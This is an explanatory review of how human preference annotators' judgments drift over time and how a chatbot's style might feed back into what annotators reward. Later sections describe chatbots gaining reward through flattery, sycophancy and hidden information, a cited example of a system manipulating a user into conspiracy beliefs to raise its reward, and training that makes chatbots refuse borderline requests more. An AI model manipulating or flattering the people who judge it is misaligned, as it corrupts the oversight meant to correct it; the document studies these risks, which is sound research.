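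- Chatbots trained on their choices show the style mainly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all when they ask for facts.
- Chatbots whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts.
- On those prompts, the affected chatbots offer much more validation relative to advice.
- When a user hints at suicidal thoughts, for example, the affected chatbots offer support more often and give fewer stock refusals.

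Only the first prediction is about annotators, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about chatbots and could come true for other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several, including deliberate design. Their main comparison is with a chatbot that has become warmer on every topic, which distress would not produce. But annotators who are not distressed would also make a chatbot warmer on only some topics if the company wanted it to comfort the bereaved and be brief about tax forms.

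Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain, low pay and little support among content moderators and people who label harmful material. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and the hypothesis that strain changes their choices still needs to be tested.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing a chatbot from the outside, using only its answers. Researchers would give it 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral factual matters and situations on the border between support and refusal, and collect at least five answers to each. Software would then measure stylistic features, such as how early the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that redirect the user to advice or resources.

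Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to try this first on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, saved after successive stages of training. The pilot is meant to check whether the measurements are reliable, and it can't test the hypothesis. Another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in Tulu's training, so human annotators' distress could have affected those ratings only through what GPT-4o had learned from people. The researchers say the pilot cannot identify the cause of any pattern it finds, and they have not reported results.

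Their example of a three-point shift, from 50% to 53%, widens the gap in reward by only 0.12. But with a penalty strength of 0.2, it would multiply the chatbot's odds of giving that kind of answer by about 1.8 at the ideal balance between reward and penalty. These figures are illustrative, and the real effect could be larger, smaller or absent.

A chart of preferences against exposure would not be enough to test the first prediction, because annotators who have seen more distressing content have usually also worked longer, learned more and judged more versions of the chatbot. A fairer test would compare people who judge the same answers in the same week after different assignments, preferably given at random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest laboratory experiments that compare annotators under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. They accept that the hypothesis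 loses support if preferences stay stable over time once researchers account for topics, model versions and changes in the guidelines. A company that stores annotator identities, timestamps and assignment histories could run that check on its existing data.

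## Whether annotators' standards rise as models improve

An annotator who called an answer good in March may call the same answer mediocre in June, after three months of reading better ones. This is a shift of standard, in which the judgment changes because the annotator's reference point has moved. Unlike contrast with the previous item, a shifted standard should persist the next morning, whatever the annotator reads first. Bai and colleagues suspected that their workers had come to expect more in this way, but they had no way to test this.

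### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a shift on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Many of the models never changed, because the developer offered a dated version or had published the weights. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of these unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

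They assume that each voter has a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. If q(a) and q(b) are the qualities of the two answers as the voter perceives them, the vote is

"both are bad" if max(q(a), q(b)) < r.

Even when the two models stay the same, this vote can become more common for three reasons. Voters may raise their threshold, they may notice more flaws, or the answers may be worse, for example because people ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues count either of the first two as getting pickier, and their data cannot separate the two.

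For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% interval about 1.36 to 2.06). The average share was 17.1%. Most pairs were on the site together for only a few months, so this trend combines many pairs whose periods overlap. Fourteen pairs received at least fifty votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

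Across the whole site, better answers and harsher voting nearly canceled each other out, so the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a model from the last month would be expected to score 78% against one from the first.

Voters' preferences between models changed much less. When voters chose one of the two answers, they picked the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, and this share had no trend in 2024. Over seven months it changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, by as much as 9.4 points, but there were few votes then. A flat average doesn't prove that voters kept weighting criteria the same way. If they came to care more about brevity, some strong models would gain votes and others would lose them, and the average might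 not change.

The main weakness is that only the models stayed fixed. Each vote concerns new answers to a new prompt, and the public data contain no text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical items. Instead, they adjusted for recorded features such as language, prompt length and seven labels for difficulty. The adjustment lowered the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts the trend was 1.30. Among prompts that recur often, which come closest to a fixed item, it was 1.61, but the margin of error includes zero.

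Prompts may also have become harder in ways that nobody recorded. The recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. The researchers calculate that unrecorded features as strongly linked to the date as the recorded ones could account for the whole trend only if all the features together explained about 23% of the variation. That is possible but seems unlikely for a single yes-or-no vote.

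Changes to the models' hidden settings are a less likely cause. A new system prompt or output limit would usually change the length of a model's answers, but the trend was still 1.16 points a month among models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The trend also persisted within the periods between website changes.

Turnover among voters cannot explain all of it either. Arena recognizes returning visitors by their network address. Votes from the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 when the same address judged the same pair again more than a month later. Several people can share an address, so some of these may be different voters. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. Later arrivals may have picked up their expectations from other chatbots before they came, or they may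 be a different kind of person. If the same holds for paid annotators, replacing a team would not bring back the old standard.

A short-lived contrast effect does not seem to be involved. Arena chooses models at random, and voters who happened to see a very strong one were no harsher than usual on their next vote.

Chen and colleagues explain the trend with adaptation-level theory, according to which people judge a thing against a reference point formed by all the similar things they have experienced. On this view, a chatbot that stays the same will seem to get worse as others improve. The explanation fits, but the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost linearly, so anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit equally well.

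### A control idea and a gain that disappeared

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University score the overall quality of seven research ideas from 0 to 10 in each of two rounds. The median gap between the rounds was 23 days. An AI system had written six of the ideas in each round. The seventh, the control, came from a published paper in the researcher's field and appeared in both rounds, in the same format as the AI ideas. Nobody told the researchers that an idea would return.

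Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the system that selected the AI ideas so that its scores matched the first-round ratings. The new selection should therefore have suited the researchers better, and its average rating was 0.29 points higher. But the average rating of the unchanged control rose more, by 0.44 points.

To correct for this, treat each rating as the sum of two parts:

rating = quality of the idea + leniency of the rater in that round.

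1. For the AI ideas, both parts may have changed, so change in quality + change in leniency = 0.29.
2. The control's quality stayed the same, so its whole change is a change in leniency, 0.44.
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves the change in the quality of the AI ideas: 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15.

Zhang and colleagues did the subtraction for each participant and averaged the results, which gave −0.156. Without a control, they would have reported that their adjustment worked.

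The correction assumes that a rater's leniency changes by the same amount for the control and the AI ideas. This assumption could be wrong if people like an idea more on a second reading, which would raise the control's rating but not a new idea's. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds. For the ideas that appeared only once, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after.

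A bigger problem is that the control's rise may be chance. Its 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, and it was statistically significant under only one of the researchers' eight methods of handling outliers. Each participant had just one control, and ratings of a single idea are so inconsistent that a person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their view had changed. Subtracting the control's change adds its noise to the result. The interval for the corrected gain, −0.77 to 0.45, includes both zero and the full uncorrected gain of 0.29, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the improvement was real.

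Another 24 people rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, for a total of 168 repeats. Their ratings rose by only 0.13 points (−0.24 to 0.51). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity with the survey does not raise ratings. The small rise also suggests that leniency may hardly have changed. Subtracting 0.13 instead of 0.44 would leave more than half of the 0.29-point gain.

The researchers also rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each quality counted toward the overall score.

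### Why one group grew harsher and the other did not

| | Chatbot Arena | Duke researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Visitors to a public website | Scientists judging ideas in their own field |
| Judgment | Choice between two answers, with an option to reject both | Score from 0 to 10 |
| Period | 15 months | About three weeks |
| What stayed fixed | The two models | The idea itself |
| Source, as presented to the judges | AI models, with names hidden until the vote | A PhD student |
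| Change | "Both are bad" up by 1.71 points a month | Control up by 0.44 points, possibly by chance |

The results may not conflict. At Arena's pace, the share of rejections would rise by about 1.3 percentage points in three weeks, and a survey of 63 people could not detect a change that small. Standards could easily have risen slowly while the ratings of one control idea increased by chance.

If the Duke researchers really did become milder, the reason could be what they were comparing the control with. They rated the AI ideas well below the control, so after reading several weaker ideas in the first round, they may have found the control more impressive in the second. Zhang and colleagues say that their design cannot rule this out. The instructions also described every idea as a PhD student's, which gave the researchers little reason to expect rapid improvement, whereas Arena's voters knew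 they were judging AI and had seen it improve. In both cases, people's standards would have moved toward the quality of what they had recently seen, which was rising on Arena and mostly below the control at Duke.

The form of the judgment probably doesn't explain the difference in direction, since rejecting both answers and giving an idea a 6 out of 10 both require annotators to remember a standard. They don't need one to choose the better of two answers, because their strictness affects both equally, and this kind of judgment stayed level on Arena in 2024.

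The role of expertise is less clear. At Duke, professors and junior researchers gave the control similar ratings. On Arena, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes in the same month. However, these voters had more experience with chatbots, not necessarily more knowledge of a subject, and they may have been pickier from the start.

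The earlier results from exams and image descriptions are at least consistent with a moving reference point, because those graders and checkers showed little shared change in strictness and the work they judged was not improving from month to month. Chen and colleagues propose testing this directly by having people use either stronger or weaker AI for a while and then rate the same saved answers.

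### Concepts that widen as examples become rare

Annotators who look for errors may also change their standard because errors become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the scale throughout. For the others, this share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

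The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, when they told participants to stay consistent, and when they offered the most consistent participants a $10 bonus. It also appeared when the share of blue dots fell abruptly. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

The effect also appeared in judgments closer to those annotators make. In one experiment, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes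 itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss. It holds that people judge an item partly by where it lies between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among recent items. For the severity of a flaw in an answer, this can be written as

judged severity = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × share of recent answers with milder flaws.

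Suppose w is 0.5 and a flaw is halfway between the mildest and the worst. If half of the recent answers have milder flaws, its judged severity is 0.5. If the chatbot improves until 94% of recent answers have milder flaws, the judged severity rises to 0.72. An annotator who flags everything above 0.6 would ignore this flaw at first and flag it later, without having decided to change anything.

The theory also predicts an exception when the few remaining errors are much worse than before. If they double the range, the borderline flaw lies only a quarter of the way along it. Its judged severity is then just under 0.6, and the annotator still ignores it. Albrecht and Spektor report that extending the range in this way has reduced or eliminated the effect in experiments.

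Later evidence is mixed. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* describes a small widening of what people count as mental illness. Ammalainen and Eppinger write in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, do not show the effect. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's bodies but not men's. They also consider it unclear whether the widening lasts or depends on the items people have just seen. If it disappears overnight, it is closer to a sequence effect than to drift.

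Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed 51 people, each of whom did it both with and without feedback. As blue dots became rare, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, but fewer when they were told after every dot whether they were right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they rarely say "blue" any more and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious.

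In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, the widening did not appear in people who had first done the version with feedback. They seem to have kept the cautious standard they had just learned.

People searching for a target are usually more likely to miss it when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, mostly laboratory searches for things such as weapons in luggage or signs of disease in scans. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, and feedback after every trial strengthened this reluctance. The smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high. The paper also reviews applied tasks without feedback, in which the widening was weak for images of skin lesions and did not reliably appear for cancerous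 blood cells or road hazards.

### When annotators look for rare errors

These experiments lead to opposite predictions for annotators who flag errors in a chatbot's answers. In a hypothetical project, annotators check 1,000 answers in March and another 1,000 in June. Clear errors fall from 300 to 60, while borderline cases stay at 200.

| | March | June, same standard | June, wider concept | June, narrower concept |
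|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear errors flagged | 300 of 300 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Borderline cases flagged | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Total flagged | 350 | 110 | 180 | 68 |
| Apparent fall since March | | 69% | 49% | 81% |

A wider concept of an error makes the chatbot appear to have improved less than it has, while a narrower one makes it appear to have improved more and lets 12 clear errors through. The narrower concept is worse for safety because the reward model learns no penalty for the errors that annotators miss.

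Which prediction applies depends on the task. Deciding whether a highlighted sentence is rude is like judging a dot, because the whole item is in view. Without feedback, the annotator's idea of rudeness may widen as rude sentences become rare. Finding one false date in a long answer is more like searching luggage, and annotators will probably miss a larger share of false dates as they become rare. Telling annotators how they did on gold items may also make them more cautious, though most of the evidence comes from feedback on every item, not occasional checks. None of these experiments used chatbot answers, so the predictions need testing on real labeling work.

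A widening concept of a bad answer could contribute to the trend on Arena, where bad answers became rarer and nobody told voters whether they were right. But the laboratory effect arises within a single session, while Arena's trend continued for more than a year and included first-time voters.

### What a rising standard does to training and to scores

A rising standard can help training. If a chatbot improves until annotators accept 95% of its answers, the label "acceptable" says little about any particular one. The average information in a yes-or-no label is

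−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits,

where p is the share of answers accepted. That is 0.29 bits at 95% and 0.88 bits at 70%. Annotators who expect more therefore continue to separate good answers from better ones. Preference data can remain useful too, provided that annotators still choose the same winners.

Rising standards cause problems when developers use labels that depend on a threshold. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer accepted in 2023 would be more likely to be rejected in 2024. A model trained on both years' labels would learn a mixture of two standards. Developers who discard pairs in which annotators rate both answers as bad would have fewer comparisons left. On Arena, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 points a month. If annotators come to consider more requests harmful, a chatbot trained on their labels may start refusing borderline requests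 that it used to answer.

A rising standard also makes scores from different dates incomparable. Suppose annotators accept 80% of one chatbot's answers in March and 80% of its successor's in June. The company might conclude that the new chatbot is no better. But if the same annotators judge the March answers again in June and accept only 70% of them, the new chatbot is ahead by 10 points. Conversely, a company that attributes every drop in ratings to stricter annotators could overlook a model that has become worse.

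Chen and colleagues showed that unchanged models can serve as the control. Of the 18 unchanged models with the most data, 17 appeared to be getting worse, and "both are bad" ratings rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's results. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month. The subtraction removes anything that affects all the models alike, including harder prompts, so it makes the scores more comparable but does not identify why they changed.

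Developers may not want to remove the whole shift. If people now rely on chatbots for more demanding work, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may no longer meet their needs, and a score based on the 2023 standard would not reflect that. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing two figures, one measured against a fixed standard and one against what people currently accept.

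## Whether exposure to a model's style changes what annotators reward

Chatbots have habits, such as opening with a compliment, answering in bullet points or closing with an offer of more help. Annotators on a long campaign may meet these habits thousands of times. If this makes them like the habits more, their choices will teach the next reward model to favor them, and training will strengthen them. The chatbot would then have helped to change the people whose job is to correct it. This conclusion rests on five premises:

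1. Annotators see a great deal of one model's style.
2. The exposure changes their criteria weights.
3. The change favors the style they have been seeing.
4. The change lasts until the next round of training, and most annotators share it.
5. Training on the annotators' choices strengthens the style.

The evidence for each premise comes mostly from different people doing different tasks, and it is weakest on whether the change favors the style.

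Annotators on company projects probably do get heavy exposure to one style. An annotator who compares 50 pairs a day reads 3,000 answers during a typical six-week contract, and many of them come from versions of the company's own chatbot. Public datasets can be more varied; the answers in PRISM came from 21 models. Annotators also read chatbots outside work. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 of the people who had rated answers for PRISM in 2023, and found that the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% by 2025. This outside reading adds to the exposure at work if the other chatbots write like the company's, and dilutes it if they don't.

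### Changed criteria, deception and existing tastes

An annotator might choose a confident medical answer over a cautious one in June for at least three reasons. The annotator may want accurate doses but mistakenly believe the dose in the confident answer is right. The annotator may have liked a confident tone since the first day. Or the annotator may have preferred the cautious answer in March and changed after months of reading confident ones. Only the last case is drift. A company could try to distinguish these cases by showing the same pair to a newcomer, and by telling the original annotator the facts and asking again.

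| | Would a newcomer usually choose the same answer? | Would the annotator reverse the choice after learning the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived about this item | Yes | Yes |
| Taste held from the start | Yes | No |
| Criteria changed by exposure | No | No |

Given how often people contradict themselves, the company would need to do this for many pairs.

Several well-known chatbot faults can arise without any change in the annotators. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that RLHF can push a chatbot to win the current comparison through flattery, an authoritative tone or hidden information. All of these can work on an annotator whose standards stay the same. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that evaluators prefer certain words, but so slightly that the link has gone unnoticed,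 and that training turns this preference into a conspicuous habit. It tests this with pairs of texts matched as closely as possible in content and length but containing different numbers of those words. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in a chatbot's first answer multiplied the odds that people chose it by 1.57. People could have had both preferences on the first day of a campaign, so long answers and overused words are not evidence that exposure changed anyone.

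### Evidence that exposure changes judgments

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that an AI system can shift a person's own judgments. Fifty people looked at arrays of 12 faces and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, and at first people called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more arrays, and after each answer they saw the verdict of an AI system that called about 65% of arrays sad. By the last block, people were calling 61.4% of the arrays sad, even though they always answered before seeing the AI's verdict on that array. Another group saw other people's verdicts instead, and their judgments did not change.

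People also seem to be poor judges of this influence. In a second experiment, participants who judged the direction of moving dots thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments is closer to the situation of annotators, who see a chatbot's answers but not its verdicts on which answer is better. People viewed pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which drew white men 85% of the time. Afterwards they were more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager. People who had viewed abstract patterns did not change. Seeing the outputs was enough to change what people thought was typical, but that is different from what they think is good. An annotator could likewise come to expect bullet points without liking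 them.

Ratings of chatbots can also rise with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per day, including among people whose chatbot remembered nothing from earlier sessions. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change, so they had not simply become more generous. But the rise doesn't show that anyone's criteria changed, because the topic changed every day, people may have learned to ask better questions, and no comparison group started on the fifth day.

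### Liking, boredom and suspicion

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like a thing more after encountering it repeatedly, even if they gain nothing from it. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repeated smelling improved ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant odors but not of unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If repeated exposure to a chatbot's style works the same way, annotators might come to like its unremarkable habits but still dislike the annoying ones.

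Chatbots rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so the effect would have to carry over from particular answers to a style. Two papers give some reason to think it can. *Implicit structured sequence learning* describes a "structural" version of the effect, in which people who have seen items built on a hidden set of rules prefer new items that follow the same rules. In the language experiments in *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, ratings of repeated sentence constructions rose early by about half a point on a seven-point scale, then leveled off well below the top.

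Annotators get far more exposure than the people in most of these experiments, and liking does not keep rising with exposure. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles, Montoya and colleagues found that liking typically rises at first and then declines, in an inverted U. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten presentations reliably increase liking, but for some kinds of stimuli the effect can reverse, especially after 30 or more. An annotator could read 30 answers in the first morning. A common explanation, described in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, is that people first learn that a new thing is harmless, which is pleasant, and later get bored, sooner if the thing is simple. On this account, annotators should tire of a stock phrase before they tire of a way of organizing an argument.

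*Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* reports that liking tends to rise with exposure in experiments where people look first and rate later, but ratings tend to fall where people judge continuously. Annotators judge continuously, so they seem more likely to get bored with a model's style than to like it more.

Exposure can also help people notice faults. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, discuss an earlier experiment in which students came to like lesser-known Impressionist paintings that they had seen more often. Their own experiment used landscapes by John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, whose work many critics consider kitsch. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* reports that people liked Kinkade's paintings less after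 more exposure, but that this did not happen with Millais's. More exposure to a chatbot's habits could make annotators like them more or less, depending on whether the habits are good.

#### Four weeks with one style

The most relevant experiment on chatbots is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, by adjusting its internal activations. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold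 ones rose by 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the styles and showed no clear trend.

If annotators react like this, exposure makes them like a warm style less and a cool one more, so it doesn't generally favor the style they have been seeing. But after a month, people with a warm version were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than people with a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. Choosing the better answer probably depends more on liking than on wanting, but an annotator who has come to think of the chatbot as a friend might also choose differently.

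The lead may also have shrunk because people's reference points shifted rather than their tastes, since each person talked to only one version and may have come to treat it as normal. If they had compared the versions side by side at the end, they might have chosen the warm answers as often as on the first day.

#### What annotators and readers report

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* reports interviews with five annotators after a month of labeling influence techniques in AI-written dialogues. All five said they had become more critically aware of AI-generated content, and texts that seemed unrealistic annoyed them. This is weak evidence against the idea that annotators grow fonder of AI text with exposure. The task had trained them to look for manipulation, which may have made them suspicious, and nobody tested whether they now chose AI text less often.

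Other experiments show that some readers do prefer AI prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people compare short literary passages by AI models with passages by trained writers, without saying which was which. The readers were 28 graduates of creative writing programs and 516 other people with a college education. The published odds ratios imply that the creative writing graduates judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, and the other readers about 57%.

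The experiment can't show that general readers have grown used to chatbot prose. The two groups differed in training and probably in what they liked to read long before chatbots existed, and the researchers did not group them by how much AI text they had read. The trained writers may even have read more of it. To show that exposure changes a person's preferences, researchers would have to ask the same person about the same passages before and after exposure. The trained writers' dislike of AI prose also depended on the text. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, which removed many of its clichés, trained writers chose its passages 58% of the time and general readers 70%.

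Beliefs about who wrote a text can also affect choices. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One passage was by the writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the labels were swapped. An annotator who learns to recognize the company's chatbot effectively has a label for every answer. Their choices could then shift with their opinion of the chatbot, even if they weigh length, tone and accuracy as before.

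### Whether the change lasts and whether annotators share it

*PRISM-X* covers the longest period, from November 2023 to September 2025. In that time, 76.0% of participants increased their use of AI and 4.0% reduced it. When shown the descriptions they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though 46.8% edited the text, mostly in small ways. The only request that became clearly more common was for personalized guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%.

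This suggests that two years of growing exposure did not overturn people's stated ideals. But people readily agree with their own words, and a general description can still fit after large changes in how much they value each quality. Someone who asked for "clear and honest answers" in 2023 could have come to care twice as much about length since then and still endorse every word. People's stated choices also differ from their behavior. In *PRISM-X*, people's ratings and the prices they would pay identified the same favorite among four models 72.3% of the time. Explicit measures like these agreed with behavior, such as which model people spoke to first or wrote to most, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Behavior may not be the more accurate measure, since people may write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them, but stable stated ideals don't show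 that people's choices stayed the same.

The same experiment contains a better test of actual choices, although it was designed for another purpose. The researchers had fine-tuned two models on the 2023 ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and one that also adapted to each individual. In 2025 they showed the same people an answer from each of four models and asked for their favorite. People chose the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a model that received a description of the user in its prompt 17.7%. So preferences from 2023 still predicted choices two years later. But much of the advantage came from longer answers, and a liking for longer answers could persist while subtler tastes change. Nobody judged the same set of answers in both years, and only about a third of the original 1,500 participants took part again.

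Whether annotators would change in the same direction is even less certain. When Kirk and colleagues sorted people in the four-week trial by their individual trends, liking rose for about 59% and fell for about 41%. If annotators split this way, much of the change would cancel out in the pooled data. The real split may be less even than it looks, because noisy ratings produce some upward and some downward trends even when everyone is changing in the same direction. Turnover could make a shift look shared if annotators who strongly dislike the chatbot's style quit first.

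### What training adds

There is good evidence that training strengthens the traits people reward. In *PRISM-X*, an AI grader scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, both on ten-point scales. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait.

Glickman and Sharot show how noise in labels can magnify a small bias. The people who labeled their training data called 53% of the face arrays sad, and the AI system trained on those labels called 65% sad. When the researchers instead used accurate labels with the same small majority of "sad," the system called 53% sad, but with random labels in the same proportions it called every array sad. Random labels gave it nothing else to learn, so always choosing the more common answer matched them best. Annotators' choices are noisy too, so a small shared preference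 could grow in a similar way, although the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. Amplification alone isn't evidence of a feedback loop, because training would also magnify a preference that never changed.

#### Would training favor changing the annotators?

In principle, exposure to a model's style can change what annotators reward. Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning so that the AI's actions can change the person's reward function, R_θ. Here θ stands for everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one of their examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first (a reward of −100), but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who loves it (+100 each time). A system that adds up Bob's rewards over three or more steps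 gets the highest total by converting him.

RLHF usually judges one response at a time, so training doesn't directly reward a response for making annotators easier to please next month. Carroll and colleagues caution that a short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence people, since some influence, such as clickbait, brings immediate reward. But a slow change in annotators' taste would be a side effect of ordinary training and wouldn't require a chatbot that pursues it. Systems trained on months of reactions from the same users are more like Bob's.

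Collecting new labels may not undo a change in what annotators reward. Carroll and colleagues call one version of this problem reward lock-in. In their example, once the system has changed a user's preferences, he will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories whenever someone updates the reward model.

#### An illustrative loop

A simple equation shows when such a side effect would stay small and when it would grow. The numbers below are invented.

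d(t + 1) = (1 − r)·d(t) + e·(s + k·d(t))

- d(t) is how far annotators' taste has shifted toward the style by round t.
- r is the share of the shift that fades before the next round.
- e is how much one round of exposure to one unit of the style changes their taste.
- s is the strength of the style at the start.
- k is how much training strengthens the style for each unit of shift in taste.

The part in brackets, s + k·d(t), is the strength of the style that annotators see in round t. If ek is smaller than r, the shift settles where fading and exposure balance:

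d = es / (r − ek)

If ek is larger than r, each round adds more to the shift than fades, so the shift keeps growing. For example, suppose r = 0.2, e = 0.05 and s = 1. With k = 2, ek is 0.10 and the shift settles at 0.05 / (0.2 − 0.10) = 0.5, which leaves the style at twice its original strength. With k = 5, ek is 0.25, which exceeds r, so the shift never settles. The column for k = 0 shows the effect of exposure if training did not respond to the annotators' shift.

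| Shift in taste after | k = 0 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 10 rounds | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 20 rounds | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.65 |
| 50 rounds | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10.47 |

After five rounds the three cases are still close together, so a company that checked only then might be unable to tell a harmless shift from a runaway one. The last figure for k = 5 is unrealistic, because long before that point annotators would notice that the answers had become absurd, and the effect of exposure would probably level off.

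The two values of k are not extreme. If d is a difference in reward and the style's strength is measured in log-odds, then k = 1/λ at the ideal balance between reward and penalty, where λ is the strength of the penalty, so k = 2 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and k = 5 to λ = 0.2. This assumes that the penalty is always measured against the original chatbot. If each round starts from the latest version instead, the style can build up even when taste stays constant.

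The sign of e matters more than its size. If annotators get tired of the style, e is negative and the loop corrects itself. With e = −0.05 and k = 5, the shift settles at −0.05 / 0.45 = −0.11, and the style falls to 44% of its original strength. Variety also helps, because if half of what annotators read comes from models without the style, e is effectively halved to 0.025. With k = 5, ek is then 0.125, below r, so the shift settles at 0.33.

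Nobody has measured e or r for people who compare chatbot answers, and the evidence on exposure does not settle whether e is positive. A company could estimate k by training two copies of the same chatbot on sets of labels that differ by a known shift in taste. *PRISM-X* shows how one round of training on people's existing tastes changed a model's style, which is a different quantity from k.

### The experiment that would decide the matter

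No published experiment appears to have assigned preference annotators to read different models' outputs for several weeks and then tested them all on the same comparisons. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues came close, but its participants talked to one chatbot and never judged a common set of answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which people had 12 sessions with an assigned chatbot, and a separate test in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. Offering the three-week participants that choice before and after their sessions would have tested whether exposure changed which chatbot they chose.

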